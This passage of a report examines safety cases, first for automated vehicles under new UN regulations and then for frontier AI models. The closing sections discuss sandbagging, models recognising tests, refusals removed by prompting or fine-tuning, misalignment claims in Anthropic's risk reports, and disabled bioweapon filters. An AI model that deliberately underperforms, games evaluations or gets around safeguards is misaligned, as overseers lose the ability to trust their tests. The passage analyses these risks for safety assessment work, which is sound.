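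Open Autonomy also scatters the documents but includes a partial remedy. Its engineering pillar uses fault trees, which show how combinations of causes lead to a hazard and how often the developer expects each cause to occur. Its operating pillar then requires evidence that those rates are accurate. If the fault tree gave late video a rate of one request in 10,000, the log would show that it happens 50 times as often. The remedy fails if nobody included late video in the tree.

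No arrangement keeps every related document together, because the documents are related in too many ways. An assessor can compensate by choosing a few incidents, such as the blocked crossing, and following each one through every relevant branch of the case. This takes longer than assigning one reviewer to each branch, but it tests the connections that separate reviews are most likely to miss.

### Using a template without just filling it in

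A common template would save each developer from inventing a structure and remind authors of topics they might forget. A small company that built only the shuttle might not think to write claims about its own safety culture, but "Live It Right" would prompt it to. Assessors would also know where to look. Two robotaxi companies that used the same structure could compare their answers branch by branch, which is very hard with Waymo's hazard groups and Aurora's principles.

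Authors may wrongly treat an empty box as a request for a document. York's patterns have blanks in curly brackets, so a team can change "{AS} is sufficiently safe" to "The shuttle is sufficiently safe" in a few seconds and have what looks like a conclusion without doing any reasoning. Hawkins and colleagues intend a real case to expand on the general form at the top of their pattern, but a team close to its deadline might well stop there.

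The snow example shows what can happen when the template has a gap. The original template had two claims about leaving the ODD: that the lorry correctly measures conditions such as snowfall, and that it correctly concludes when it has left its ODD. Loba and colleagues then added a third, that this conclusion triggers a manoeuvre to bring the lorry to a safe state. An author who only filled in the original template could have produced excellent evidence for both claims even if the lorry kept driving after recognising that a blizzard had put it outside its ODD.

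Removing a branch from a safety case can be as risky as never including it. Aurora dropped claims about safety drivers from its driverless case because nobody is at the wheel, which is a sound reason. But if the shuttle's developer dropped the same claims, it might forget that its remote assistants also need training and rest. If developers wrote down a short reason for each deletion, reviewers could challenge it.

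Wagner and Carlan see the main difficulty as giving safety case writers enough content without prescribing too much. They keep the upper levels of their template general and leave the details to each project. This makes the template widely usable, but a developer can also fill in the general levels without thinking hard about its own vehicle.

Starting from existing evidence has a similar problem. Loba and colleagues warn that a team that collects reports first and writes the argument afterwards will tend to build the argument around whatever it has. Waymo partly works this way, writing claims to fit the methods its staff already use. Favarò and colleagues defend this as a way to keep the case true to what the company does. They contrast it with writing claims from the top down and then trying to match real work to them, which is also a real risk. Waymo's top-down review of whether its criteria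 are sufficient is essential because a case built only from existing methods would leave out any test that nobody had thought to run.

Beuse and Lieu argue that a legal requirement could turn the safety case into a "check-the-box exercise" that companies carry out for the sake of compliance. Aurora has an obvious interest in avoiding such a mandate, but the concern is reasonable, since a company that fears penalties has less reason to write down its own doubts. Beuse and Lieu would prefer every company to share its safety case openly. So far, voluntary sharing has given the public only four levels of Aurora's claims and a description of Waymo's method, and each company decides what else to show.

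## What regulators now require a safety case to contain

Companies will soon have less choice about what they show regulators. On 24 June 2026 WP.29, a UN forum where governments agree common vehicle rules, approved two regulations, the first global ones for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Both require the manufacturer to produce a safety case.

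### Two regulations with nearly the same content

There are two regulations because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that leaves each country to write the rules into its own law. The United States and China have joined the 1998 agreement. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the drafters developed the two regulations in parallel to keep the technical requirements the same.

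Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. Individual countries can also opt out of applying it from that date. UN News had reported in June that entry into force would take roughly a month, which doesn't match the formal notice.

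GTR 26, by contrast, binds a manufacturer only where a national government has adopted it, even though the regulation already exists. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a vote by WP.29 establishes a global technical regulation, after which each country is expected to start adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

The treaties also reflect two ways of controlling what goes on sale. Under type approval, an approval authority would review the shuttle and its safety case, and would have to be satisfied before the shuttle could enter service. Under self-certification, the American system, the developer would declare that the shuttle met the federal standards. NHTSA would step in later, through enforcement or a defect investigation, so it's possible that nobody outside the company would read the safety case until something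 went wrong.

Mutual recognition makes the first authority to assess a safety case important. When the draft was under discussion in January, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The UK replied that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This limit is practical because few small countries could staff a team to assess driverless vehicles, but people at the shuttle's crossings may then depend on the judgement of an assessor in another country.

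### What the UN text means by a safety case

In both regulations, the safety case concludes that the system is safe, which is closer to UL 4600 than to ISO 26262. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes the safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is "sufficiently safe for market introduction". The draft that GRVA adopted in January requires claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

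The regulation sets the main claims, which are that the system is free of unreasonable risk and that it performs "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". A developer can't replace these with a claim that is easier to support, although ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 would allow it. The developer can still choose the narrower claims that support them.

The argument in a safety case must explain the choice of tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires the safety case to say how the developer selected its scenarios and to give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where coverage means how fully the tests represent the situations the vehicle will meet. The scenarios must include normal driving, situations that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a dead sensor.

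Evidence comes from virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads. Assessors check whether the combined coverage of these tests is "sufficient to support the ADS safety case claims" and whether the tests are suitable as evidence "in terms of coverage, consistency, and relevance". Relevance is the most useful of these criteria. An assessor could reject the shuttle's detection report, with its 300 perfect runs on a dry track, as irrelevant to a claim about wet days, even though its results are consistent.

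The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes rule out a mileage total with no account of which conditions the miles covered. They don't exclude mileage as evidence, and one of the three kinds of testing takes place on real roads. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, therefore overstates the regulation when it tells readers that "miles driven is not evidence".

It also calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion. An assessor can fail a case for poor coverage, but the paragraphs give no figure for what is reasonable. Suppose the shuttle's developer lists six crossings, three kinds of weather and four kinds of pedestrian, which makes 72 combinations. The developer sets a target of 90 per cent and tests 66 of them, or 92 per cent. If the assessor then asks about umbrellas, each combination splits into one with an umbrella and one without. The shuttle and the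 tests haven't changed, but the 66 tests now cover only 46 per cent of 144 combinations.

### How the safety case fits with the other duties

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the regulations rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service. The safety management system covers how the company operates, including who is responsible for safety, how it trains staff and how it manages risk over the product's life. The approval process includes an audit of this system. The safety case covers a particular driving feature. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) thinks requiring both is significant because a company needs a process for keeping its claims true after each software change.

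The manufacturer must promptly notify the authorities of critical occurrences, send them short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences, and periodically report wider trends.

Each duty offers a chance to catch the shuttle's umbrella problem. An auditor of the safety management system might ask who chooses the training pictures and how they check for missing groups. An assessor of the safety case might ask how many tests took place in rain. If both missed the problem, only in-service reports could reveal it, and with one injury expected every five years, that could take a long time. Trend reports could reveal it sooner, but only if the failures are logged. The shuttle can't log a person it never detected, so the operator would need another source, such as street cameras or pedestrian complaints.

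The safety case also helps determine what counts as a failure in service. In July, a group working on the official guidance revised the passage on vehicles that fail to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as being stopped at the roadside. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new text covers a vehicle that doesn't reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. The group also removed provisions about where the vehicle chooses to stop, and postponed dealing with cases where that choice contributes to a collision.

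Suppose the safety case specifies that the shuttle will stop in its lane after a fault, and it stops across the entrance to the hospital's ambulance bay. Under this wording, the stop would not count as this kind of failure because the shuttle did what its safety case describes. Koopman and Widen say older definitions miss harms such as delays to emergency vehicles, and here the guidance leaves those delays largely to whoever writes the safety case. An assessor who reads "stops in lane" before approval should ask where on the route that would be dangerous.

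### Requirements and assessments that don't match

Regulation 185 puts requirements for the driving system in section 6, requirements for the manufacturer in section 7 and instructions for assessing both in section 8. In September 2026 the UK submitted a list of inconsistencies between the sections. GlobalAutoRegs' summary describes requirements that no assessment provision covers, assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement, and parts where the two don't match directly. The UK asks whether to keep section 8 as it is, align it, simplify it, merge it into the other sections or remove it.

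If a requirement has no matching assessment provision, the manufacturer must meet it without knowing what will satisfy the assessor. An assessment provision with no matching requirement is worse, because a manufacturer could meet every requirement in section 7 and still fail the assessment.

Small differences between the paragraphs on coverage can matter. The one in section 7 calls for reasonable coverage of "the ODD and its boundaries". The one in section 8 calls for coverage of "foreseeable operating conditions and events in the intended area of operation", including, in Foretellix's paraphrase, conditions beyond the boundaries of the ODD. The shuttle's ODD excludes snow. A developer who read only section 7 might test what happens when snow starts to fall, since that is the boundary. Under section 8, an assessor could also ask what the shuttle does if it meets lying snow halfway to the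 hospital, because snow is foreseeable in the town. Section 8's wording is better here, so removing the section without moving this text elsewhere would weaken the regulation.

GTR 26 has a more minor version of the problem. Its main paragraph numbers are two lower than those in Regulation 185, but some references in one annex still use Regulation 185's numbers. For example, a reference to paragraph 6.3.1.1 should be to 4.3.1.1. In November the drafting group proposed correcting these references, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

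Canada submitted a related paper in November 2025 on verifying the traceability of safety claims, which GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists among the working documents. A claim is traceable if a reader can follow it to its evidence and follow the evidence back to the claim. If manufacturers had to show this, they would need to record every link. If the shuttle's developer then used a detection report for release 3.1 to support a claim about release 3.2, the mismatch would be easier to find. An assessor could also check a sample of links in far less time than it takes to read thousands of pages. But a traceable claim can still be false, because a link shows only that somebody connected the claim to a piece of evidence, which may not support it.

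### What counts as a new traffic situation

WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, called a sentence in the draft guidance on safety cases factually incorrect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The sentence used the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows" and treated traffic behaviour as part of the operational design domain (ODD), but the definition of an ODD doesn't include it. WMG's correction mentions traffic behaviour separately and adds traffic density and new types of "dynamic element", meaning things that move.

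The difference in wording could affect how much new evidence a manufacturer needs. The shuttle's developer might want to run the same vehicle in a second town where the roads, speed limit and weather are the same, so the ODD is unchanged. However, the second town has electric scooters for hire, twice as many people at its crossings, and drivers who overtake stationary buses. Under the original wording, the developer could argue that a matching ODD covers these differences. Under WMG's wording, it would have to consider the scooters as a new type of moving object, the crowds as a change in density and the overtaking as traffic behaviour, and explain why its existing tests still apply.

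### The competent and careful driver

The regulation compares the system with a competent and careful driver but doesn't define how such a person drives. In May the UK proposed guidance that the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies this standard, allowing for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes two approaches the UK would permit. One compares the system with a reference driver, such as a mathematical model of an attentive driver. The other is based on behaviour. For the shuttle, it might mean listing what a careful driver does at a crossing and checking that the shuttle does the same.

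By July the proposal also described the driver as a "general concept" and let manufacturers combine approaches, with no presumption that one was better than another. It added that anyone using data on real drivers should select and interpret it appropriately.

The choice can determine whether the shuttle passes. For example, a reference driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop from 20 kilometres an hour in 8.1 metres. The shuttle reacts in half the time but brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, perhaps to protect standing passengers, so it needs 9 metres. If someone steps out 8.5 metres ahead, the driver stops in time and the shuttle hits them at about 5 kilometres an hour. Under a behaviour-based approach, the developer could instead show that the shuttle gives way to everyone who is waiting, never exceeds the limit and waits until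 the crossing is clear, all of which it might do more reliably than any human.

A developer that can choose the comparison will be tempted to pick one its vehicle passes. The duty to explain the choice gives some protection against this, and an assessor could add more by asking how the vehicle performs under the other approach.

### When a weakness becomes reportable

Manufacturers must report performance problems that amount to an unreasonable risk, so the meaning of "unreasonable" matters here too. The draft guidance listed factors that might indicate such a risk. SAE, the engineering society, proposed in May that these factors should be examples to consider and not necessarily constitute an unreasonable risk by themselves, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, the manufacturer would analyse a problem's frequency and severity before deciding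 whether the risk was unreasonable.

A July proposal would go further by deleting the references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall limits on hazard exposure, and by changing "suggests" to "could suggest", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

Suppose worn brakes lengthen the shuttle's stopping distance from 9 metres to 12, while it still detects people from 15. Nobody has been hurt, but its margin has halved from 6 metres to 3. The deleted words would have given the operator a clear prompt to consider reporting this, but now it could reasonably wait, since the shuttle still stops short of the crossing. Deleting those words seems a poor choice, because a shrinking margin is a useful leading indicator. SAE's point is still fair, since a regulator who received a report of every small variation would soon stop reading them.

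The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, has a similar complaint about injury reports. It objects that a threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage.

### Guidance that may come after the rules

Much of this wording is in the Guidance and Interpretation Document, which accompanies both regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the document offers explanations and examples "without introducing new obligations", so manufacturers are not formally required to follow it. But an assessor who has to decide what "reasonable coverage" means will probably look there first, so a change to an example could matter as much as a change to the rules.

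In May some countries wanted to finish the guidance document early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The drafters discussed nearly 60 requests for changes in June and July. The working party responsible for automated vehicles then sent a revised version to WP.29 for its November session. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that a vote could follow in March 2027. If Regulation 185 takes effect at the end of January, the first applicants may have to rely on draft guidance for some weeks. This needn't cause much trouble, since the draft is public and few manufacturers will have a complete safety case ready immediately.

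Work on the regulations themselves will take longer. A new group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and must deliver proposals by January 2029. Its topics include the safety case and end-to-end AI systems. Japan has pointed out that such systems make it hard to reproduce a fault or find the cause of an accident, and wants the group to consider whether they need their own requirements. The group's mandate requires rules to be technology-neutral, so any special requirements for end-to-end systems will need careful wording.

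The UK has raised two questions that would affect the shuttle. The first is whether to add requirements for what a vehicle does when it expects remote help and doesn't get it. The developer would then have to show what the shuttle does at a blocked crossing when the control room doesn't answer. The second is whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, as it can with tyres or lamps, so that a supplier could have its system assessed once and sell it to several shuttle makers. But the UK and its approval agency warn that requirements may be hard to divide, that one company might withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. All of these problems would apply to the detector company, which has never seen the shuttle's route.

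### The EU, Britain, China and the United States

| Place | Main rule or guidance | Who decides before launch | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | In force; latest consolidated text dated 24 March 2026 |
| Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government | Statement of Safety Principles in draft |
| China | National regulation based on the draft of GTR 26 | Government | More detailed than the UN text |
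| United States | Voluntary guidance | Manufacturer | NHTSA taking comments until 31 July 2027 |

The EU acted before the UN, setting up type approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Like Regulation 185, it applies the test of unreasonable risk and requires companies to operate a safety management system. A company with an EU approval should therefore already have much of the material for a UN safety case, though it may still have to write the argument that connects that material.

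Besides technical approval, Britain's Act requires a vehicle to be authorised as self-driving, for which it must be able to travel safely and legally without a human in control. The Statement of Safety Principles is supposed to tell ministers and manufacturers what "safely" requires. British law refers to "careful and competent" drivers and the UN to "competent and careful" ones, and manufacturers will hope that the two standards are the same. The UK's proposals on the UN guidance suggest that it wants this too, since they let a manufacturer account for national differences within one method.

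China's representative told the UN working party in January that China had based its regulation on the GTR draft and added more detailed provisions to suit its national system. The extra detail removes some guesswork for manufacturers, but it also means a safety case accepted in Europe may be incomplete in China.

The United States has moved least towards requiring safety cases by law. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket (a public file for comments) on topics for new guidance on automated driving. The possible chapters include one on safety cases and another on safety management systems. NHTSA plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and combine them later. The guidance will be voluntary, so an American developer could decline to write a safety case, but it would need one to sell in Europe.

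American law partly explains the caution. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable enough for a manufacturer to certify its own compliance, and it is hard to certify that an argument is convincing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the GTR internationally, but in February it told NHTSA that the GTR's rules on safety cases and safety management go beyond what federal standards normally cover because they regulate companies' internal processes. It suggested putting any duties to keep documents or file reports in a separate kind of regulation.

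### Outcomes and thresholds

The argument for regulating outcomes is much the same as the one Cullen made after Piper Alpha. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the British law firm Shoosmiths, describes Regulation 185 as part of a shift from prescriptive rules to a more flexible, outcome-based model. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also prefers performance-based requirements (AAMVA, 2026).

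A single detection distance for all vehicles would be hard to choose. If the rule required every vehicle to detect pedestrians from 50 metres, the shuttle, which stops in 9 metres, would need expensive sensors for no obvious benefit. A lorry travelling at 90 kilometres an hour could obey the rule and still hit someone. If it reacts in half a second and slows by 5 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop. Requiring each developer to show that its vehicle can stop in time avoids both problems.

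The objection is that words such as "reasonable", "sufficient" and "robust" leave the decision to the assessor. Regulation 157, an earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping, has the same problem. It requires the system to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* calls a soft requirement because the regulation has no strict metric for it. Two authorities could read the shuttle's coverage figures, and one could accept 92 per cent while the other asked about umbrellas. Since members of the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals, the developer would have a good reason to apply to the one that accepted the figure.

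Carmakers and consumer advocates agree that the comparison with a human driver is too vague, but they disagree about the remedy. The Alliance says the comparison "lacks objective measurement criteria", and Consumer Reports says it is insufficient without them. The Alliance wants measurable criteria for particular scenarios and doubts that outside reviewers would help, because a review of a company's processes depends on the reviewer's judgement. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment and warns that without it safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

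The Alliance is right that a reviewer's judgement is subjective, but so is the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer has a financial interest in selling the vehicle. The Alliance's preference for measurable criteria is more persuasive, though NHTSA can write tests only for things someone has already thought of, such as umbrellas.

Precise wording can also make a requirement too strict. The draft GTR says that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", with no exception for unavoidable ones. The Alliance objects that no vehicle can meet an absolute rule, because sensors can be blocked, people are unpredictable and braking takes distance. If someone steps out from behind a van five metres ahead of the shuttle and is hit, whether the shuttle complied depends entirely on how "cause" is interpreted. The Alliance would return to the vaguer standard of unreasonable risk, which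 shows that manufacturers don't always want precise rules.

Consumer Reports' proposal to keep fixed standards alongside the safety case seems the best of these options. Fixed tests would set a minimum that no assessor could waive, and the safety case would cover whatever the tests left out. Assessors would still differ in how they judged the safety case. UN members have set up workshops, first held in October 2026, to exchange interpretations and encourage uniform practice. If authorities used them to share anonymised safety cases they had rejected and explain why, developers could learn more about what "reasonable coverage" means than they would from a definition.

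## How the same terms are used for general-purpose AI

An assessor who doubts the shuttle's safety case can visit its six crossings. A general-purpose AI model has no route, single task or ODD to check. It may draft letters for one customer and write software for another. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, from conventional tools by this range of purposes.

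*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a language model's abilities after training it to predict text. Nobody has to decide in advance that the model should be able to find security flaws in software, whereas the shuttle's developer decided that it should brake for pedestrians and then built it to do so. A model's abilities also depend on the tools around it. A model that summarises invoices for an accountant might probe a bank's computers if another customer gives it a web browser and lets it run programs. The context of any claim about the model should therefore include its tools.

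The most important claims in a safety case for a general-purpose model are often about what the model can't do, whereas most of the claims in the shuttle's safety case are about what the shuttle does.

### The four components proposed in 2024

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of a safety case from British defence and divides it into four components, which mostly match the terms used for the shuttle.

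| Component | What it contains | Nearest terms for the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | The safety requirements that the case argues the system meets | Top claim |
| Arguments | A hierarchy of claims and the developer's confidence in them | Lower claims and argument |
| Evidence | Results, with an account of how the developer produced and checked them | Evidence |
| Scope | The system, its safeguards, who can use it, and assumptions | Context and assumptions |

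The match is poorest for scope, which combines context and assumptions. In their example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, so the context is a kind of access instead of a set of roads. The scope also allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Once performance has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case. Suppose users find a trick in the third month that improves performance as much as the developer had expected in two years. The model, its safeguards and its users are the same, so the context still holds, but the assumption about improvement is false. A developer who treated both as "scope" and checked only the access rules would miss this.

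The example objective is that the system has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the rule used for road deaths, showing this from experience alone would take 30 million years of service without such an event. The number is therefore useful only if an argument connects it to something people can test. For this reason, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) used "no unacceptable risk" instead of a number in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. That wording is more honest, but someone else still has to decide what risk is unacceptable.

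AI companies already had safety frameworks, company-wide policies that set capability thresholds and specify what the company will do when a model reaches one. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case covers a single system and must also justify the thresholds. Showing that a model stays below its developer's threshold would not explain why staying below it is safe, just as showing that the shuttle meets its developer's 15-metre detection rule would not explain why 15 metres is enough.

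### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues worked out one branch of such a case in CAE. They chose an inability argument, which holds that a model can't do something harmful even with no safeguards in place. They considered this the simplest kind of argument to make, and developers mostly relied on it in 2024. A shortened version of the template follows.

- Claim: The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed.
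  - Claim: It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks.
    - Claim: It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
      - Claim: Its results on a set of discovery tasks stay below the apprentice threshold.
      - Claim: Its results on a set of exploitation tasks stay below the apprentice threshold.
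  - Claim: It poses no unacceptable risk through novel attacks.

The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. Testers can let the model work alone, have a person supervise it, or give it to human volunteers and measure how much it helps them. The evidence at the bottom of the safety case is the test results and an independent review of how the testers got them.

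The move from infrastructure to practice tasks is a substitution step, like using a prototype's brakes to stand in for the shuttle's. Its side claim is that the tasks and thresholds are good proxies. Experts can support this claim, as can experiments that measure how non-experts and apprentices score without the model. The template's defeater for this claim is that testers under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly on.

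Some side claims have no support, and some of these are safer to assume than others. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack, which is true by definition. Another is that testers can underestimate a model only by not trying hard enough or because the model deliberately does badly (known as sandbagging), which is an empirical claim that could easily be wrong.

Developers need to test only the "easiest" harmful scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for models as for people. A model might fail partway through a beginner's exercise and still find a subtle flaw in 10,000 lines of code.

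The branch on novel attacks has a different weakness. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the template relies on three pieces of evidence: monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this attaches evidence to a claim with no argument in between. Monitoring shows only that the developer might notice a novel attack. To show that the risk is acceptable, the argument would also have to establish that the developer would notice in time and act. Goemans and colleagues list doubts about both as defeaters, since harm may come faster than the response and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. The emergency plan would hardly work for a model that anyone can download and copy.

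### "It failed our tests" and "it can't do this"

Careless testing of the shuttle's detector, perhaps with a dirty camera, tends to make the shuttle look worse than it is, but careless testing for a dangerous capability makes a model look safer than it is. This is because the developer wants the model to fail at the dangerous task, and a poor prompt, a missing tool or a bug in the practice system can cause that failure.

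A model can fail every try in a test and still succeed for an attacker who tries more often. Suppose a model has a 1 in 50 chance of solving a task on each independent try. A tester who gives it ten tries will see ten failures 82 per cent of the time. Ten failures are only about 1.2 times as likely from a model that can't do the task as from this one, so they are very weak evidence of inability. An attacker who gives it 200 tries will succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time, and will know when it has worked.

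Better prompts and tools widen the gap, so Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving both until further effort yields little. They also recommend fine-tuning, or extra training on examples of the task done well. A model that still fails after this is much more likely to lack the ability, and they argue that sandbagging would be hard to sustain under fine-tuning. Their defeaters still apply, because the examples may suit the model poorly, and a hostile government may have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training material.

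The developer can partly address this with a cautious threshold. If apprentices solve 40 tasks in 100, the developer could set the limit at 25, so that a moderate improvement after release would not make the model better than the apprentices. But to choose the margin, the developer has to guess how much better other people will be at getting results from the model.

The tests directly support a claim like "With these tools, this fine-tuning and ten tries at each task, the model solved 12 tasks in 100." It takes several more steps to conclude from this that "The model can't help a non-expert attack a power station." The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's stealth tests had the same difficulty.

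### Evidence from before the tests

Feakins and colleagues think frontier AI safety cases start too late. In their account, these cases argue that a model is safe to release because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with testing as only one step. They suggest that developers could, for example, change a model's training to limit what it can do with chemical and biological weapons, and use that change in the safety case.

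Evidence about the training data would strengthen an inability claim by giving a reason for the model's failures. If the developer had removed every detailed description of software flaws from the data, a poor score on the discovery tasks would be easier to believe. The comparison with engines is limited, though, because an engineer can calculate roughly what a bird will do to a fan blade, while nobody can yet calculate from training text what a model will be able to do. Safety cases for AI therefore have to rely more on tests than those in aviation do.

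At least one developer has started to look earlier, at training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI wants this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and doesn't claim to have met it.

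### A taxonomy for AI systems

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tried to sort the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases into types. They found 1,235 papers by searching four digital libraries and another 807 by following the references of nine well-known papers. After searching further and discarding duplicates, irrelevant papers and weak ones, they had 112 studies, all collected by August 2025. A few of these are older works that aren't about AI.

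| Element | Types |
| --- | --- |
| Claims | Assertion-based (safe outright, or as safe as something else); constrained (safe within stated limits); capability-limited (safe because it can't or won't do something) |
| Arguments | Demonstrative (safeguards together suffice); comparative; risk-based; causal; capability-oriented; normative (it follows a standard) |
| Evidence | Empirical; comparative; model-based; expert-derived; formal; operational; mechanistic (from the model's inner workings) |

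Lee and colleagues give inconsistent vocabulary as one reason for their work, remarking that teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim". This is plausible, since one team might mean that spelling mistakes don't change a model's answers, and another that users can't trick it into ignoring its rules. But Lee and colleagues didn't compare how organisations use the phrase, so the remark shouldn't be quoted as a finding.

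Some types of claim are easier to tell apart than they look. "Safe when interacting with text-only inputs" is a constrained claim, and "processes text only" is a capability-limited one. If a user uploads a picture, the constrained claim no longer applies, and the capability-limited claim is false if the system reads the picture.

Other types do overlap. Arguments from following guidelines appear under both "risk-based" and "normative", with the same example, and arguments from dependability also appear twice. Formal verification has its own type of evidence but also appears under "mechanistic". The line between claims and arguments is blurred too. One example of a comparative argument is that a system's error rate is no higher than a human's, but that is a claim, because it is either true or false. The argument would be the reason why matching human error is safe enough.

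Lee and colleagues say the overlap is deliberate and that their types are perspectives rather than separate categories. That's a fair defence if an author uses the list as prompts. It works less well for finding out which types are most common, another use they have in mind, because two people could count the same safety case differently.

The most serious overlap is between a model that can't do something and one that refuses to. Both count as "intrinsic" limits here, and one example puts "not capable of causing serious harm" next to training that makes the model refuse. Goemans and colleagues separate the two because a model that refuses still has the ability, and someone may find a prompt that gets past the refusal or remove it with a little fine-tuning. The summary of reasoning types also labels such arguments "deductive", although a finite number of refusals in tests can't guarantee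 that the model will refuse next time.

The survey's findings about existing practice are probably more useful than its categories. Many cases include a claim that a system is no worse than some baseline, but no information on whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe. At most a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after release, which is surprisingly few for systems that change so often.

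### Anthropic's risk reports

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes it and reports its test results. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, which are much closer to safety cases. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues for an explicit top claim, that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It limits the claim to harm caused largely by the model's own actions and rates the risk "very low but not negligible".

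Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has most of the parts of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, which here means a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend, has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", serves as a side claim about completeness. A list of limitations includes what would be defeaters in CAE, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Sandbagging, which Goemans and colleagues treated as hypothetical in 2024, now has its own sub-claim.

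The claims also contain Toulmin's qualifiers, which GSN leaves out. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It is supported by four sub-claims, each with a different reason why such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" meant 10 per cent and "somewhat unlikely" 30 per cent. With two of each, multiplying these probabilities would give less than 0.1 per cent if the four reasons were independent. If they all shared a weakness, the probability might be no lower than 10 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask what the four reasons have in common before accepting "very unlikely".

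A claim can also cover less than its readers suppose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August report. About 50,000 contractors had used models through accounts on which a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological requests. Test results for the filters could have been accurate and still not have applied to those 133 million exchanges.

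### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

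METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" would have hidden why METR accepted the claim, and Anthropic would not have learned that it needed a better survey.

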